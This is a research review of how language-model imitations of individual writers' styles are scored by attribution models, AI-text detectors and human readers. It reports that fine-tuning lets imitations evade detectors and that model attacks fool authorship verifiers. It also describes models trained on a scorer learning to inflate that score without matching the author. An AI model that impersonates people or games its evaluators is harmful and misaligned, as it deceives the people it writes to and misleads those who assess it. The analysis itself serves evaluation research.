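The forensic methods that Zeng and Nini tested mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations. As an example of the imitation such methods have to detect, they describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but linguists found that he used them for a different grammatical purpose. A scorer that only counted semicolons would have treated this as a match.

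To see whether the imitations were any better than chance resemblance, Zeng and Nini compared how often each method rejected them with how often it rejected real texts by the wrong person. This is a comparison with the floor, and the methods disagreed about the result:

- LUAR and STAR, another authorship embedding, rejected the imitations more often than the human texts on all three corpora. By these measures the imitations were below the floor, as in PersonalBench.
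- LambdaG, which compares grammar after masking the content words, rejected them slightly less often on all three. So did a method that ranks the target author against a set of impostors.
- AdHominem, a neural network, gave many scores near zero, meaning that it couldn't decide.

The imitations may therefore have captured a little of the target's grammar, but LUAR and STAR may also have detected signs of machine writing, such as the imitations' more varied vocabulary.

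Every imitation in a corpus was a rewrite of the same source text. This kept the content constant, so differences between target authors couldn't come from the subject. A weakness is that each corpus's result depends on how easy that one text was to rewrite. For the text messages and tweets, the source text was a string of unrelated messages.

### Why the other verifiers accepted so much

Text written without samples of a person's writing can score far above the floor in one test and well below it in another, depending on what it shares with the text it is compared with. Wang and colleagues' verifiers accepted most imitations of news and email, even those written without samples, probably because each imitation shared its content with the original. The verifiers didn't accept everything, since their overall accuracy implies that they accepted at most 18% of real news pairs by different authors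 and 19% of such email pairs. In PersonalBench, by contrast, LUAR compared the imitations with posts about other things, and those written without samples scored below the floor.

When the email samples came from a single topic, acceptance fell from 95% to 81%, roughly the level without any samples, but the separate measure of style hardly changed. This also suggests that the verifier was responding to something other than style.

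On blogs, content helped much less, and the verifier's result is closer to the attribution model's. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 19% with samples. The ceiling is at least 78%, so the samples closed between 12% and 16% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Measured with the attribution model, they closed 28%, which still left most of the gap.

### Fine-tuned models

Sawant suggests that closing the gap will probably require training rather than prompting, and leaves that test to future work. The obvious experiment would be to fine-tune a model on each of the 50 bloggers and score it on LUAR against the same floor (0.626) and ceiling (0.756). Other studies have tested fine-tuned models, but with different reference points.

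*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. The method, EDITORS, first trains the model on plain statements of what each passage says. It uses the result to find the parts of the model's internal activity that mainly carry content, then suppresses those parts while training the model on the original passages.

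Six attribution models then scored the output. The table shows the results when the prompt also specified the content. BLEU measures how much the output shares short word sequences with the author's training texts, so a higher number means more reuse.

| Method | Style score | Preservation of the requested content | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4 | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
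| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

On real passages by the 30 authors, the six attribution models' accuracy ranged from 43% to 82% and averaged 62%. If the style score is comparable with this accuracy, EDITORS came within about 7 points of the ceiling. GPT-4 followed the content almost perfectly but was far behind on style.

These results call for caution because four of the six scorers were trained with EDITORS, although all six ranked the imitation methods in the same order. The authors had also published books, which give a model far more to learn from than a few emails.

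Copying can also produce a good style score. A version of EDITORS that first trained on the authors' original texts scored 54.1 for style, almost the same as the main version, but its BLEU rose to 45.6 and its content score fell to 39.2. Scorers can also recognise an author in a passage that doesn't make sense. All six attributed one EDITORS passage to the novelist Hamlin Garland, although its narrator has no home to go to yet is also "a tramp who had a home".

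A smaller study found much less success. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, trained models of four sizes to turn AI-edited paragraphs back into one scientist's prose. The overall quality score was about 0.69 out of 1 for every size. This raw score needs a baseline too, because the formula gives 0.35 to a program that returns its input unchanged, before adding any credit for authorship or for resemblance to the scientist's original paragraph.

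The separate measures were less favorable. An authorship classifier put the probability that the scientist wrote the rewritten paragraphs at only 0.51 to 0.53, and a comparison of punctuation, sentence length and similar features showed almost no improvement. The classifier had learned to separate the scientist's paragraphs from AI rewrites of them, not from other people's writing, so even a high probability might have shown only that the text sounded human. Chakravorty concludes that the system was better at removing signs of AI editing than at recovering personal style.

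Fine-tuning also lets a researcher train a model directly on the score. *AuthorMix*, which combines adapters trained on several authors to imitate a new one, rewards the model for moving towards the target in STAR's embedding space. The researchers therefore also scored it with a second style embedding that they had not used in training. Any test of a model trained this way needs a similar check, since the model may have learned to raise its score on one embedding without writing more like the author.

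### AI-text detection as a second measure

An AI-text detector can help explain a low or high attribution score. Attribution compares the text with particular people's writing, while detection checks whether it looks like human writing at all. Two imitations with similar attribution scores can get very different detection results. In Wang and colleagues' email test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each closed about 60% of the attribution gap, but GPTZero classified 17% of GPT-4o's emails as human and 54% of Gemini's. GPTZero may, however, be better at detecting OpenAI's models.

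The two measures can also respond differently to the same change. When the researchers chose Reddit samples of about the same length as the text to be imitated, the share of imitations that GPTZero classified as human rose from 11% to 52%, but attribution accuracy stayed at about 35%.

Fine-tuning seems to make imitations much harder to detect. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared prompted imitations of authors with imitations by models fine-tuned on each author's complete works. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts but 3% of those from fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none from fine-tuned models. Neither detector flagged any of the human texts.

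This suggests that training can remove much of the style that lets detectors recognize prompted imitations, at least when there are whole books to train on. It doesn't show that the author's own style replaced it, because a model trained on a different novelist might evade the detectors just as well. A tester could check this by scoring each model's texts against its own author and another author from the same genre. If detection falls equally across the models, but each model's texts become more similar only to its own author's, the models have probably learned something specific to those authors.

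## Checking the score against human readers

An attribution score shows whether a classifier would name the author. Testers often want to know instead whether a stranger who has read some samples would agree, whether someone who knows the author would be convinced, or whether the author would accept the text as their own.

The same email can get different answers to these questions. Suppose a model copies Ana's habit of leaving two spaces after a full stop but otherwise writes in its own style. A classifier that counts characters may attribute the email to her, and a stranger comparing samples may see nothing wrong. Her sister may find the email oddly stiff, and Ana may refuse to send it.

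Malik and Awan measured how much AI rewriting erases the signs of authorship that a computer can detect. They warn that readers who know the author might still recognise the rewritten text, and they call for studies of human recognition. Few such studies exist, and most are small.

### Strangers who have read samples

The largest study is Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, cited in the previous section for its detection results. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should say. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned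 GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

Readers then saw a real passage by the author beside two imitations, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the imitation that better captured the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one:

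odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

In the formula, p is the share of comparisons that the AI text wins. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that it won 74% of the time, not 89%. The table gives p for style, with the odds ratios in brackets. The percentages for prompted models were calculated for this report using the formula.

| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
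| Trained writers | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

Trained writers clearly preferred imitations written by people to those from a prompted model, while general readers had no preference. So whether a reader would agree with a score depends on whether they are trained in writing.

The general readers also disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

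kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Trained writers agreed with each other more than general readers did about the style of prompted imitations, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.10. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected less agreement among general readers because their tastes differ. Differences in taste explain disagreement about quality better than disagreement about style, since every reader had the same real passage to compare with. Many general readers probably couldn't tell which imitation was closer to it. But they weren't always guessing, because they chose the fine-tuned text in 80% of comparisons.

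The trained writers may have rejected some passages for sounding like a machine rather than for sounding unlike the author. When the models had only a prompt, the odds that these readers would choose a text for style fell by a factor of about six with each one-point rise in its AI detector score. The GPT-4 judge's choices in the DITTO tests were ambiguous in the same way.

The study also can't show that anyone would mistake the fine-tuned models' text for the author's. Readers always compared it with another imitation, written by someone who had worked from 20 excerpts, while the model had trained on all of the author's books. Including a second real passage among the options would have provided a ceiling, by showing how often readers choose the author's own writing. The 2,160 judgements of style for fine-tuned models concern only 30 AI passages, one per author. But the AI passage won most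 of its comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, so the result doesn't depend on a few who are easy to imitate.

### Short messages

Untrained readers judge authorship less accurately when they have less to read. For *The Impact of Message Length and Medium on Imitation Attack Creation*, Lazbin paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to imitate messages by three target authors. Ten other people read four messages by a target and judged whether a fifth was by the same person. On average, half of the fifth messages were imitations, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

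| Type of message | Approximate length (characters) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | 90 | 54% |
| Tweet | 120 | 44% |
| Email | 300 | 62% |

Only the result for emails was significantly better than guessing. With ten readers and three targets, the exact figures mean little, but they fit the low agreement among general readers of literary passages.

Part of the problem is that the messages are so short. Ninety characters is about 17 words, which may be too few for anyone to identify the writer, so a reader's failure to spot an imitation of that length is poor evidence that the imitation was good. This also matters in criminal investigations. Gupta and Ishihara cite the cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' names and copied subtle habits to mislead investigators.

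Unreliable readers also hide real differences between methods. Lazbin's readers were right 55% of the time overall. If one method were closer to the author in 90% of comparisons, readers this accurate would choose it only 54% of the time, by the formula for a judge's errors in the section on language-model judges. Testers should therefore check human readers on real writing before relying on them, as with any other scorer.

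### Readers who know the author

Someone who knows the author's writing has already read far more of it than a tester could show, so they don't need samples. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, the model answered each one four times, and participants tried to pick his answer out of the five. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports 425 participants, including 25 experts on Dennett.

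*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), which shares an author with the experiment, reports that the experts were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%. Ordinary participants did not do significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing. If an expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed, the share recognised, k, satisfies 0.51 = k + (1 − k)/5, which gives about 39%. On that assumption, the experts were guessing on about three questions in five, even with a model from 2020. They could also use their knowledge of Dennett's opinions, so the result reflects content as well as style.

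In an informal test, the novelist Vauhini Vara persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model fine-tuned on her work. Lit Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* reports that Mahajan, a novelist and a friend of hers for decades, could not tell her passages from the model's. Vara had deliberately chosen difficult passages, including a couple that she thought could pass for AI, so the test was harder than one with passages drawn at random. It also involved only one author.

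The best evidence on ordinary people's emails comes from Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who built the email assistant Panza. They ran three trials, each with two writers and evaluators who knew them both. For each of 24 prompts, the evaluators received four emails and matched them to four models. Two of the models had been trained on the writers' emails, and a third on the emails of an Enron employee called Jeff. The fourth was an ordinary Llama model that could look up old emails.

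The evaluators matched the two authors' models correctly about 64% of the time, which the researchers compare with 25% for random guessing. That baseline is probably too low. The evaluators usually identified the Jeff model (78%) and the Llama model (87%), which left two emails to match to the two authors, and a guess between those would be right half the time. In one trial, the figures for the two authors were only 54% and 45%. The models seem to have captured something individual, but less than the comparison with 25% suggests. The design has the strength that all four models answered the same prompts, so evaluators couldn't use the subject of an email to identify the model.

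In another test, Nicolicioiu and colleagues asked each author's acquaintances whether each email was credible as the author's or looked like a bot had written it. The table combines the results for five authors, with five emails of each kind per author.

| Source of the email | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|
| The author | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Panza, trained on most of the author's emails | 28% (7 of 25) |
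| Panza, trained on 75 emails | 32% (8 of 25) |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 64% (16 of 25) |

The real emails provide a ceiling, which most studies with human readers lack. Acquaintances doubted 24% of them, so even good imitations shouldn't be expected to pass every time. They doubted 28% of the emails from the fuller version of Panza, which closed 90% of the gap between the Llama baseline and the real emails. However, the margin of error on the 4-point difference between Panza and the real emails is about 24 points, so Panza could be much easier to spot than these figures suggest. Acquaintances also varied, and one of them accounted for five of the seven suspicious emails from the fuller version.

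### Asking the author

The author seems to be the best judge of whether a text sounds like them. Shaikh and colleagues came close to asking authors for this judgment in their user study of DITTO. They recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting language models. Each person chose four email-writing tasks. They supplied two example emails for each of two tasks, and the other two tasks were for testing.

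Two of the five methods, DITTO and ordinary fine-tuning, trained a model on the four examples. The other three prompted GPT-4 few-shot, zero-shot, or with instructions that the participant had written and refined. Each method produced one email for each test task, and participants compared every pair of emails for that task without knowing which method had produced which. This gave ten comparisons per task and 320 in all, with each method appearing in 128.

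| Method | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 88 | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 66 | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | 60 | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 35 | 27.3% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant. But the 128 comparisons involved only 32 DITTO emails, each used four times. The margin of error on 68.8% would be about 8 points if all the comparisons were independent, but about 16 if only the emails were.

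The interface asked participants which email they preferred for the task, not which one sounded like them. Someone who writes abrupt emails may prefer a more tactful one when asking a professor for a favour. GPT-4 also helped write the examples, so they may not show how each person writes unaided. Preference may be the better test for a writing assistant, but it is weaker evidence that attribution measures what authors recognise as their own style.

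Participants may also have been avoiding GPT-4's style. Its emails contained more stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well", than DITTO's did, and mentioned "trust" and "initiative" even to close collaborators. Including a DITTO model trained on another participant's examples would have helped show how much this mattered.

The GPT-4 judge in the main DITTO tests also ranked DITTO first and zero-shot prompting near the bottom, which modestly supports using it to find large differences. A more informative check would give the judge the same 320 pairs and count how often its choices matched the participants'.

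Usefulness is also a separate measure, because a draft can be useful for getting the facts right even if the user has to rewrite every sentence. Six people who trained Panza on their own email rated the results from 1 (not useful) to 3 (very useful). Two fine-tuned versions averaged 2.56 and 2.65, compared with 2.10 for Llama with access to old emails.

Even asking people directly whether a text resembles their writing would have problems. People choose function words largely without thinking, so they may not notice when a model gets them wrong. That could help explain why people who edited a model's text in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* left so much of its style in place. Authors may also remember their real emails, so those emails are hard to use as a ceiling. Old emails that the author has forgotten would work better.

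### When the measures disagree

Human readers could help a tester choose between automatic measures, which often disagree. In PersonalBench, Sawant scored 1,000 generated blog posts in three ways: with LUAR, with the judge's list of style traits, and with a comparison of how often the post and the blogger used 60 function words. The correlations between these scores were close to zero.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
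|---|---|
| LUAR and traits | 0.013 |
| LUAR and function words | 0.026 |
| Traits and function words | 0.067 |

Even in the most strongly correlated pair, one measure accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. Sawant concludes that the three measures capture different things and that none can replace the others.

Noise could explain part of this, because random errors pull a correlation towards zero:

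observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The trait lists changed from one extraction to the next, and LUAR is unreliable on single posts. But even if each measure had a reliability of only 0.3, meaning that 30% of its variation isn't noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as 0.15. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The posts were also very similar. One model wrote them all, and the average LUAR scores of the four methods differed by only 0.024. Measures can rank similar imitations differently and still all distinguish one human writer from another. A tester could check this by calculating the same correlations on pairs of human texts, with some pairs by the same author and others by different authors.

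The best method also depended on the measure. The style profile came first on function words and traits, but not on LUAR or the judge's same-author verdicts. The method with no information about the blogger came last on all four. These results support the conclusion that information about the author helps a little, but they don't support a ranking of the ways to supply it.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested Panza with two measures that, they report, together correlated strongly with human preferences. BLEU compares each generated email with the real one, and MAUVE compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of real ones. They also tested each person's model on other people's prompts. MAUVE was between 0.6 and 1.0 when the model and the emails belonged to the same person and close to 0 otherwise, but BLEU hardly changed. A tester using only BLEU would have concluded that personalisation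 did nothing.

A better way to choose a measure is to decide whose judgement matters, collect a modest number of those judgements, and see which measure predicts them best. The judge would be the user for an assistant that drafts someone's emails, or the people who would receive the messages for a study of impersonation. Averaging several unrelated scores would not solve the problem, because the average may not correspond to anything a reader notices.

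### Training a model to raise the score

Training the model on the same measure used to test it can produce a caricature, because the text that a classifier scores as most typical of an author may be quite unlike the author's usual writing.

Suppose Ana averages three exclamation marks per 100 words and Ben averages one. Both rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a text with x exclamation marks per 100 words, the evidence in favour of Ana is:

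log [P(x | Ana) / P(x | Ben)] = 2x − 4

| Text | Exclamation marks per 100 words | Evidence for Ana | Probability that Ana wrote it | Distance from Ana's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical text by Ana | 3 | 2 | 88% | 0 |
| Caricature | 6 | 8 | 99.97% | 3 standard deviations |

The classifier assigns Ana a higher probability of having written the caricature than of having written her own text, because every extra exclamation mark makes Ben a less likely author. A model rewarded for this score would learn to keep adding exclamation marks. A measure of distance from Ana's average would penalise those additions.

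Developers usually limit such behaviour by penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. In the framework that Shaikh and colleagues use to derive DITTO, training maximises the average value of:

r(text) − β × log [π(text) / π₀(text)]

Here r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in DITTO's loss formula, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give a text. The best model under this rule gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(text) × exp(r(text)/β).

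Suppose the reward is the evidence for Ana, the caricature's reward is 6 higher than the typical text's, and the original model was equally likely to write either. With β = 1, the trained model would be about 400 times as likely to write the caricature as the typical text, compared with only 2.7 times as likely with β = 6. But a stronger penalty also keeps more of the model's original style, so the tester can't remove the exaggeration without losing some of the imitation.

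DITTO doesn't use an attribution score as its reward, but its results show why the starting point matters. When Shaikh and colleagues updated π₀ to match the model after every round instead of keeping it fixed, the win rate on CMCC fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. Training for more than six rounds also worsened the results. The researchers suspect that the model fit its few examples too closely in both cases.

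They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way can earn a higher reward than the person's own examples. This is an advantage if the reward measures what a user wants, because the model may write a better email than the user would. But if the reward measures resemblance to the user, a higher reward probably means that the model is exaggerating the user's style.

People can exploit a scorer without any training on it. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment by Brennan and Greenstadt in which ordinary people read 2,500 words of *The Road*, Cormac McCarthy's spare and bleak novel, and then wrote about their own day in the third person. Two of the classifiers attributed these imitations to McCarthy half the time. The imitators had used descriptive and grim language, which is a conspicuous part of McCarthy's style but far from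 all of it. A later test suggested that the result was somewhat exaggerated, since a neural network and a classifier based on function words both did better than chance. Less conspicuous habits may be harder to fake.

Deliberate attacks by language models can fool verification models more often than simple prompts do. Gupta and Ishihara contrast GPT-4o's failed imitations in Zeng and Nini's tests with Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose attacks on verification models succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. A scorer that rejects ordinary imitations may therefore still be a poor training target, because training pushes the model toward whatever the scorer accepts, which likely includes sentences copied from the samples.

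*AuthorMix* checks its finished model with a second scorer. This works best if the second scorer has different weaknesses from the one used in training. Gupta and Ishihara tested two versions of LUAR that share a design but were trained on different collections of Reddit posts, and the two were almost equally good at separating authors. A model that had learned to fool one might well fool the other. Function-word frequencies would be a more independent check.

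No measure of style will detect damage to the model's other abilities. Some DITTO models refused to write computer programs, giving replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off the personal adapter for general requests.
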